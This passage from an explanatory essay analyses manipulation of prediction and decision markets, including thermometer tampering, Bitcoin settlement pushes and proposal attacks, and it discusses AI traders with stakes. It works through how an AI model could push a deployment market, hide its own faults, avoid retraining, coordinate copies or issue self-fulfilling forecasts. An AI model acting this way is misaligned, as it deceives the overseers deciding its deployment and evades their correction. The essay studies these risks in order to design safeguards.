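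k ≥ 2n/(mδ).

With ten judges and 1,000 contracts, a judge could gain $100 by lying. If the question is perfectly clear, δ is 1 and k must be at least $200, which pays each honest judge $100. For a question such as whether a candidate told a lie in a debate, δ might be 0.3, and k would have to be at least $667. Doubling the number of judges to 20 doesn't change the total payment, because each judge has half as much influence and needs half as much money.

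Freeman and colleagues would raise the money through trading fees. If the question is clear and no judge puts in more than 0.1% of the money traders risk, a fee between 4% and 5% is enough even in the worst case they consider, where a judge buys all their contracts at the lowest possible price. A small market needs a much higher fee, because one judge can easily hold a large part of it.

The guarantee depends on knowing the most a judge could have bet, which is hard when accounts are anonymous. Freeman and colleagues suggest choosing the judges after trading closes, so that nobody can buy contracts in a market they already know they will judge. Honesty is also only one equilibrium, because judges who all say "yes" regardless of the facts still agree with one another and may earn more.

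### A thermometer in Paris

Many markets settle on an instrument reading instead of a judge's opinion. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Polymarket settled its bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed lower temperatures. Someone had bet heavily on a high reading. Published figures for the winnings range from $14,000 to almost €30,000.

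A second spike followed on April 15. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader staked $119 that day and made $21,398 in profit. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the rise, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The trader later deleted the account.

After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France, the national weather service, complained to the airport police about tampering (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Forum users suggested that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter, but CNN reported that the exact cause was unconfirmed. The evidence made public in April strongly suggests interference but does not show who was responsible.

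Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but did not refund the earlier bets. Settlement still depends on a single sensor. If it used the median reading from five stations, a cheat would have to heat the sensors at three of them.

In August, Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather markets. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) says that people can barely control the weather and that betting on it makes insider trading much harder. That is true of the weather itself, but the Paris bets were on a thermometer reading, and a person can tamper with a thermometer.

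### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Far more money is at stake when a market settles on a price that traders can move. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, first posted in June 2026) examines a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute period no lower than it started. Until August, the contract settled on a single reading of a price averaged across many exchanges.

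In the study's model, a manipulator buys an "up" contract and then, just before the close, buys Bitcoin itself. The manipulator slightly overpays for the Bitcoin, but the purchase may raise the price enough to win the bet. Bitcoin dealers know that some late buyers are manipulators, so they raise the price less in response to late orders. The more often the manipulator attacks, the less each attack moves the price, so the most profitable plan is to attack only some of the time.

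Ordinary bettors lose even in rounds without an attack. After anyone buys an "up" contract, dealers are suspicious of late purchases of Bitcoin, including those by people with real news. This makes the closing price less likely to rise, so the buyer collects less on average than the contract cost. In the model, the manipulator and the dealer who sold the contract gain what these bettors lose. The closing price also contains less information than it would without the contract.

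The contract launched on February 12, 2026, so Dai and colleagues could compare trading before and after. In a typical five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest exchange. Yet after the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds grew by about 50%. When the bet was nearly even, and a push to Bitcoin's price was most likely to decide it, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in other periods. In those close periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should last.

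Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all. When the late trades went against a side that the market had given a chance of at least 90%, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because any large late order makes an upset more likely, whatever the trader's reason for placing it.

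The study identifies 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These 821 made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods over two months and broke even the rest of the time. Small traders lost $7.6 million in those periods, and professional dealers lost $0.6 million. The study selected the accounts for their profits in the suspicious periods, so the profits alone don't prove intent, and a few of the accounts may have been lucky.

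The most convincing evidence comes from comparing contract designs. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but trading at its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. A longer contract gives Bitcoin's price more time to move well away from the starting level, so a small push is less likely to decide the bet. In August, after press reports about the study, Polymarket began settling on an average price, and from August 14 that average covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now affects only a sixth of the average. The unusual late trading largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the study's test made $7.4 million in suspicious periods. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000.

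Some of that fall would be expected in any group chosen for its past winnings, and manipulators can open new accounts. But neither explains why the pattern on Binance also vanished. Dai and colleagues also looked for signs that manipulators had started to spread their orders over the full minute, and found none.

Decision markets can use the same remedy when they judge a project by a number that someone could manipulate. If an organisation measures a project's success by the money deposited in it on one date, the project's backers could borrow money and deposit it for that day. Averaging the deposits over several months would make this tactic much more expensive.

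### Writing the proposal

In markets such as MetaDAO's, the person who wants a decision can also write the proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers an organisation that approves a proposal if its own tokens trade at least 2% higher on the "pass" side than on the "fail" side. A proposal's author can meet this threshold without making the organisation better off.

The simplest method is to spend part of the expected payment on "pass" tokens. Suppose a proposal would pay $1 million to its author's own company for unnecessary work, and each token would be worth 98 cents if it passed. Tokens trade at $1 on the "fail" side, so the author has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02 and overpays by 4 cents a token. The author comes out ahead unless other traders sell more than 25 million tokens at that price. If the proposal fails, the author's purchases are void and the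 author loses only the submission fee.

A proposal's author can also promise useful work but keep the right not to do it. If few people sell, propping up the price costs less than the work, so the author does that, takes the money and delivers nothing. If many sell, the author does the work, which makes the tokens worth the high price. Vague terms also help the author, because sceptics may not dare to sell against a proposal whose secret details could turn out to be good news.

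Other methods change what the two prices measure. A proposal's author can submit it before an important detail is known, so that approval becomes a sign that the detail turned out well. This deliberately exploits the selection problem that keeps conditional prices from measuring an action's effects. An author can also threaten to harm the organisation if it refuses. In one example, a supplier asks for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw support if refused. The threat lowers the "fail" price to 96.5 cents, below the fair "pass" price of 99 cents, so the proposal passes. The traders have priced both sides correctly, but the organisation would be better off with a reputation for never giving in to threats.

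Some of these problems have partial remedies within the market. Letting people without tokens sell the "pass" side would bring in more money against a bad proposal, and deciding some cases at random would reduce the selection problem. But the market cannot reject a threat or an unfair contract, because its rule is to follow the higher price. According to the analysis, someone has to review proposals before trading starts and reject those with optional promises, hidden terms or threats. The reviewers could then let their own bad proposals through and block rival ones.

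A commenter thought the danger was more theoretical than practical, arguing that if an organisation approved a proposal that took 2% of its value, holders would expect more such proposals and value its tokens far lower. The commenter would value them 5% to 10% lower, which would be enough to defeat the proposal. The author replied that each proposal faces the same market test separately, so passing one bad proposal doesn't make the next more likely to pass.

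The commenter's point has some merit if approval attracts more people who want to try the same thing. Both sides argue from invented or personal examples, so we don't know how often such attacks would succeed. The case for a gatekeeper is also inconclusive. The author says human review is the only defence they know of that covers every attack, but accepts that someone may find another.

### What the rules require

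American law requires every contract on a registered exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation." The CFTC warns in its guidance that contracts that depend on one person or a small group carry a higher risk, but exchanges still offer many of them. The agency expects exchanges to be the "first line of defense", according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. The rules do not cover every exchange. The Paris temperature bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated.

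Kalshi's rule goes further than the law by banning anyone from trading on an event over which they have influence, "no matter the scale", whether or not they use that influence. The exchange has fined two political candidates $2,246 and $6,229 for trading on their own races and suspended each for five years.

Such a ban suits a public exchange better than a company deciding whom to hire. It would exclude both developers and everyone who might work with them, the people who know the most about whether the project will be on time. Taken literally, it would exclude every trader in a decision market whenever the choice of action affects the result, because every trade can influence that choice. A company could instead let insiders bet only on success. This removes their reason for sabotage but, like any ban on short-selling, gives them less reason to reveal bad news.

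## When the trader is an AI system with a stake in the answer

An AI system that trades in a decision market may gain from the decision itself, as the recruiter with the $500 commission does. Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy a new AI model. It opens a market on whether users would find a serious fault within a year of deployment. It lets the model trade, because the model may know more about its own weaknesses than anyone else does.

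The model could have a stake in the answer for several reasons. The company may have trained it to earn trading profits, in which case the market's own payments are the stake. (Under the max rule, that alone can make steering profitable.) The company may plan to retrain the model if the forecast is bad. And if the company deploys the model, it will do the work in which a fault would appear, so it may be able to affect whether anyone finds one. The model has a stake in this sense if it tends to choose trades that favour one answer, whether or not it has feelings.

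Developers set some stakes through the rewards they give a model. If a developer rewards a model for trading profit and adds the equivalent of $1,000 whenever a customer adopts the model, anyone who reads the reward formula can see that the model should give up as much as $1,000 of profit to gain an adoption. The developer can change the formula, or the sponsor can cancel the stake with Boutilier's compensation payments if it knows the stake's size.

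A model may also acquire a goal that nobody put in the formula. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, warn that training can set the right incentives on the training examples and still produce a model that pursues something else in new situations. If a model came to prefer avoiding retraining, nobody could look up how many dollars that was worth to it, and it might not value money at all. In that case, an expected trading loss would not deter it, and only the size of its trading account would limit what it could do.

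### The price of getting deployed

Suppose the true chance that users would find a fault is 60%. The company deploys the model with 10% probability if the final price is 50% or higher, and with 90% probability if it is lower. The market uses the logarithmic rule with b = $1,000, and the company divides payments by the probability of the decision it takes.

By the earlier formula for the cost of a false price, pushing the price from 60% to just under 50% costs the model an average of

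$1,000 × [0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5)] ≈ $20.

The push raises the chance of deployment by 80 percentage points, so it pays if nobody corrects the price and deployment is worth more than about $25 to the model ($20 ÷ 0.8).

A trader who knows the true chance expects to earn the same $20 by moving the price back. If the company didn't divide the payments, that reward would be only about $2, because correcting the price makes deployment unlikely, so the company would probably refund the bet. The table shows how much the model would need to gain from deployment under different conditions.

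| Condition | Smallest stake that makes the push worthwhile |
|---|---|
| As described, with no correction | $25 |
| A 50% chance that someone restores the price | $50 |
| A 90% chance that someone restores the price | $252 |
| b raised to $10,000, with no correction | $252 |
| True chance of a fault is 52% | $1 |
| True chance of a fault is 90% | $460 |

Repeating the push until it lasts doesn't change these figures, because the expected cost rises in proportion. The last two rows are somewhat reassuring, because the push costs least when the true chance is close to the threshold, which is also when a wrong decision matters least.

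A larger b makes the push more expensive but, as in the recruiter's case, raises the sponsor's risk in proportion. To deter a model that valued deployment at $1 million, the company would need a b of about $40 million. If the market opened at 50%, the company could then owe traders up to $275 million.

Position limits cap how much each trader can bet. In Wang and Pfeiffer's contract version of the market, the push takes about 405 "no fault" contracts, which cost $182. With a limit of 100 contracts per trader, the model could lower the price only to about 57.6%. It would need five accounts to make the whole push, and an AI system can probably open accounts or recruit copies of itself more easily than a person can recruit accomplices. The limit also applies to honest traders, so it would take several of them to undo a large push.

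Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits, such as PredictIt, which capped each trader at $3,500 per market as of 2025. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could accommodate single trades of up to $100 million.

All these figures hold only if the model can't affect whether users find a fault. Suppose that, once deployed, it could hide evidence and lower the chance of discovery from 60% to 30%. The contracts it bought for $182 would then be worth an average of $284, so the push would earn about $101 instead of costing $20. The push would break even if the model lowered the chance of discovery to just 55%. A model that can both trade and affect what users find therefore has a reason to hide its faults, even with no outside stake.

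### When one AI system makes the forecast

The company might instead ask a single AI system for a forecast and reward it using a proper scoring rule. The usual argument for honesty assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, in early work on scoring rules. This assumption fails for a performative prediction, a forecast whose publication changes the probability of the event it forecasts.

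Asking what would happen if the company deployed the model removes the forecast's influence on the decision to deploy, but publishing the forecast can still influence what people do after deployment. Suppose a higher forecast makes engineers search harder for faults. If the AI publishes 60%, they have a 60% chance of finding a fault, so the forecast is accurate. Each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.4 points.

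Under the quadratic rule, the AI's expected score for publishing 60% is 0.52. If it publishes 80%, the chance rises to 68% and the expected score to 0.536, although the forecast is 12 points too high. The rule gives higher expected scores for outcomes that are easier to predict. A small exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable in proportion to the size of the exaggeration, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, so some exaggeration raises the expected score.

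Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after publication. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only fixed point is not the most profitable report. Under fairly mild assumptions, the most profitable report is almost never a fixed point when it lies between 0% and 100%.

They also limit how wrong the most profitable report can be. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the error is at most the forecast's influence multiplied by its distance from 50%. In the example, the limit is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, which equals the actual error.

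The rule can also favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula for how readers react has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table applies the quadratic rule to this example.

| Published chance of a run | Chance after publication | Expected score |
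|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.892 |

The AI earns the most by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run 95% likely. If it announced a 10% chance instead, the forecast would be accurate and the bank would probably avoid a run.

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is limited. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in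 a model that also includes audits.

Whether an AI learns to exploit its influence depends partly on its training. If developers adjust a model toward the outcomes that occurred, treating them as unaffected by its forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues expect it to settle on fixed points under suitable conditions. Some forms of reinforcement learning instead reward the whole effect of a forecast, including its influence on the outcome. Hudson adds that a model could learn to exploit its influence by searching for the highest-scoring forecast, or because developers or economic competition keep selecting the systems that score best. Trading involves similar selection, since the AI traders with the most money will be those whose past trades made money, whatever the reason.

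A market can reduce the influence of any one forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market whose published forecast is the average of the traders' reports, weighted by each trader's share of the money. This limits the error in each trader's report in proportion to that trader's share. In the example of the engineers, an AI with 10% of the money would report within two points of the true chance, while an AI forecasting alone could be up to 20 points off. But if ten copies of the AI, each with 10% of the money, coordinated their reports, they would have as much influence as one AI forecasting alone.

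### Experiments with AI traders

To correct a false price, traders have to work out what other people's trades reveal. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can do this. In each market, three AI agents took turns trading in a logarithmic market on a yes-or-no question. Each agent had £1,000 and private clues, and the three sets of clues together settled the question. Galanis ran 3,500 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including small ones, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

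The experiment had four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the answer was "yes" if at least two of the three clues were "yes". At the hardest, each agent saw two of the three clues, and the answer was "yes" only if exactly two clues were "yes". All three clues were "yes", so the answer was "no". To work this out, the third agent had to reason that if the clue it couldn't see were "no", the second agent would already have raised the price to £1.

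| Difficulty | Four most capable teams, January | Four teams of newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 22% | 17% |

The percentages are the share of markets that ended within ten points of the truth. At the hardest level, the newer models were no better at finding the answer, but only about 10% of their markets were confidently wrong, compared with 30% across all twelve of the first January teams. Two-thirds of the newer models' markets ended close to 50%. A price near 50% does less harm than a confident error, but it wouldn't offset the efforts of a manipulator who wanted to keep the answer hidden.

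Agents in half of the market designs received a prompt to maximise their profits over all rounds and consider how each trade would affect other traders' beliefs. Agents in the rest received a prompt to think only about the current round. The strategic prompt had no detectable effect on accuracy in the January markets, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Theory predicts no effect, because even strategic traders should eventually reveal what they know in these markets.

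Galanis therefore looked for signs of strategy in the agents' messages. Where the rules allowed public comments, the agents' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. They were more open about their clues in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when some markets ended, but they did this even in markets they knew would last nine rounds. The first two agents also didn't become more open at their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. The January models withheld information but didn't plan ahead very well. Galanis didn't report the same analysis for the April models, and later models may plan better.

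AI systems already have access to real markets. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all support automated traders. Galanis notes that the American brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested an AI trader on recorded data from four Kalshi events in January 2026. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and already dated model, lost 2.8% of its money, while a simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises gained 1.7%. Four events are too few to rank trading methods. Recorded prices also don't respond to the AI's trades, so this kind of test can't show whether an AI can manipulate a price or whether other traders would correct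 it.

None of these experiments gave an AI a stake in a real decision. Galanis's agents were told only to earn trading profits, and nobody acted on the prices. A direct test would reward some AI traders if a particular decision were made, use the market's decision rule to make it, and vary b and the number of traders with no stake. Deck and colleagues did something similar with people who were paid for misleading forecasters. The results for AI traders could be better or worse.

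### Do trading algorithms collude?

Informed traders can sometimes earn more by trading less. In Kyle's model, when two traders both know an asset's value and compete, each orders 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset is mispriced. If they maximised their joint profit, each would order only 0.53 units. They would earn an eighth more, and the price would reveal less of what they knew.

Dou and colleagues (2025) found that trading programs can reach this kind of outcome without communicating or being told to cooperate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two mechanisms they identified. In some markets, the programs learn to hold back because a rival would punish more aggressive trading. In others, a shared learning bias makes every program too cautious.

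The difference determines whether a newcomer could break the arrangement. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one program in the copy to stop colluding, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Simple learning programs in the trading market had moved 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel. But when one traded more aggressively, its rival didn't react, and the aggressive program made more money. The programs had avoided large orders because of chance losses during learning, not because of any threat of punishment.

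Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by having it trade against copies of itself. In one version of the market, its profits were as high as a cartel's, but it ignored its rival and traded the same way when alone. In a separate pricing game, the same model learned to match price cuts after training against a rival that kept undercutting it. Two copies trained this way then kept prices high, and in four of nine training runs they responded to price cuts strongly enough to make them unprofitable. Of nine models given only written instructions, one punished price cuts.

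Cartel-like profits are weak evidence of a cartel, although AI traders can learn in training to punish rivals that stop cooperating. *Agentic Trading*, a 2026 survey, treats tacit collusion (coordination without an agreement) as a plausible risk. It adds that similar training data could lead many agents to trade in the same direction at once.

These results apply less directly to a market scoring rule. The sponsor pays traders as a group only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the final one, so a group with no outside stake expects to earn the most by making the final price accurate. The group could still profit from holding back if it can mislead other traders and take their money. The greater danger for a decision market is a group of traders who all want the same decision.

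### Many traders, or one trader many times

AI traders could make prices much harder to manipulate. In the deployment example, correcting the false price is worth $20, which may not interest a person who would need an hour to study the question. An AI could do the same work for a few cents and watch thousands of small markets at once. The price changes Rasooly and Rozzi made on Manifold lasted for weeks partly because nobody was watching closely enough for small errors, and AI traders should help with that.

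But adding more copies of one model gives little protection against errors they share. Begin and colleagues ran markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. If ρ is this correlation, N traders are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and even a million would be worth no more than that. The market was right 68% of the time, while a single copy answering alone was right 70% of the time.

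Mixing four families of models reduced the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to a common stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In one set of models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The quiz focused on popular misconceptions, so it may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes. Models with different private information would probably differ more.

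The same study included traders instructed to bet against the truth. When eight of the ten traders had these instructions, the market was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% when the models debated the answer. In a further test, the saboteurs followed a rule to skip trades when the honest side was already confident, and accuracy rose to 77%. Begin and colleagues read this as evidence that the cost of moving a price deters manipulators. But the researchers supplied the rule, and the saboteurs had nothing to gain outside the market, so we can't tell from this test whether a model with a large stake would give up.

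A common stake can prevent corrections even if the copies never communicate. In the deployment example, a copy that restores the price expects to earn $20 but lowers the chance of deployment by 80 percentage points. If it values deployment at more than $25, it does better by leaving the false price alone. One well-funded trader with no stake could restore the price even when a thousand such copies would not. A market's protection depends on how much money is held by traders who have different information and nothing to gain from the decision, and the number of accounts is a poor guide to that amount.

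### Safeguards and the routes they close

The available safeguards each close a different route to profit:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the forecaster from the actor | Winning a bet by causing or hiding the result | A stake in the decision itself |
| Random choice with divided payments | Steering the decision to earn more from the market | An outside stake larger than the cost of steering |
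| Independent rivals | Leaving a false price uncorrected | Shared errors, shared stakes and a well-timed last trade |
| Settlement by people | An AI ruling on its own bets | Evidence that the AI produced or can alter |
| Disclosure of stakes | Hidden conflicts that an operator knows about | Goals that nobody knows the model has |

The case for separating the forecaster from the actor is strongest when the AI would carry out the action. But separation achieves little if both are copies of one model with a common goal. The company also loses what the model knows about its own faults. One compromise is to let the model bet only that users will find a fault. It could then reveal bad news about itself but couldn't push the price down to get deployed. But it would gain from causing a fault, so the company would have to keep these bets small.

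Random choice helps against an outside stake only by making the price less influential. If a low price raised the chance of deployment from 40% to 60%, instead of from 10% to 90%, the model would need a stake of about $101 to make pushing the price down worthwhile. But the company would also make the wrong decision more often.

The company could also replace the sharp threshold with a gradual rule. Suppose the chance of deployment rose steadily from 10% at a price of 100% to 90% at a price of zero. A model with a $25 stake would then gain the most by moving the price only about half a percentage point. Some manipulation would always be profitable, but a small stake could no longer reverse the decision. However, the company would deploy the model 42% of the time at an honest price of 60%.

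Rival traders are most useful if they come from different developers, have their own sources of information and don't benefit from the same decision. Joint scoring, which pays forecasters for beating one another, needs the same kind of independence. A company could also reserve money for a trader whose only job is to look for false prices just before the market closes.

To settle the market, the company could ask several people to judge whether users had found a serious fault, as in the earlier schemes for judges who may hold bets. These judges would need records that the deployed model can't edit. If they relied on the model's own summary of its errors, the model could affect the ruling even though it had no vote.

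Disclosure makes the other safeguards easier to apply. The company could require each operator to state which model is trading, what its training rewarded and how the decision would affect it. It could then apply one position limit to all copies of a model, and other traders would know which way a model might have an incentive to push the price. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use, and monitor how many independent forecasters a market really has. An operator can't disclose a goal it doesn't know its model has, so the company would still have to limit how much any one model can trade, even one that appears to have no stake.
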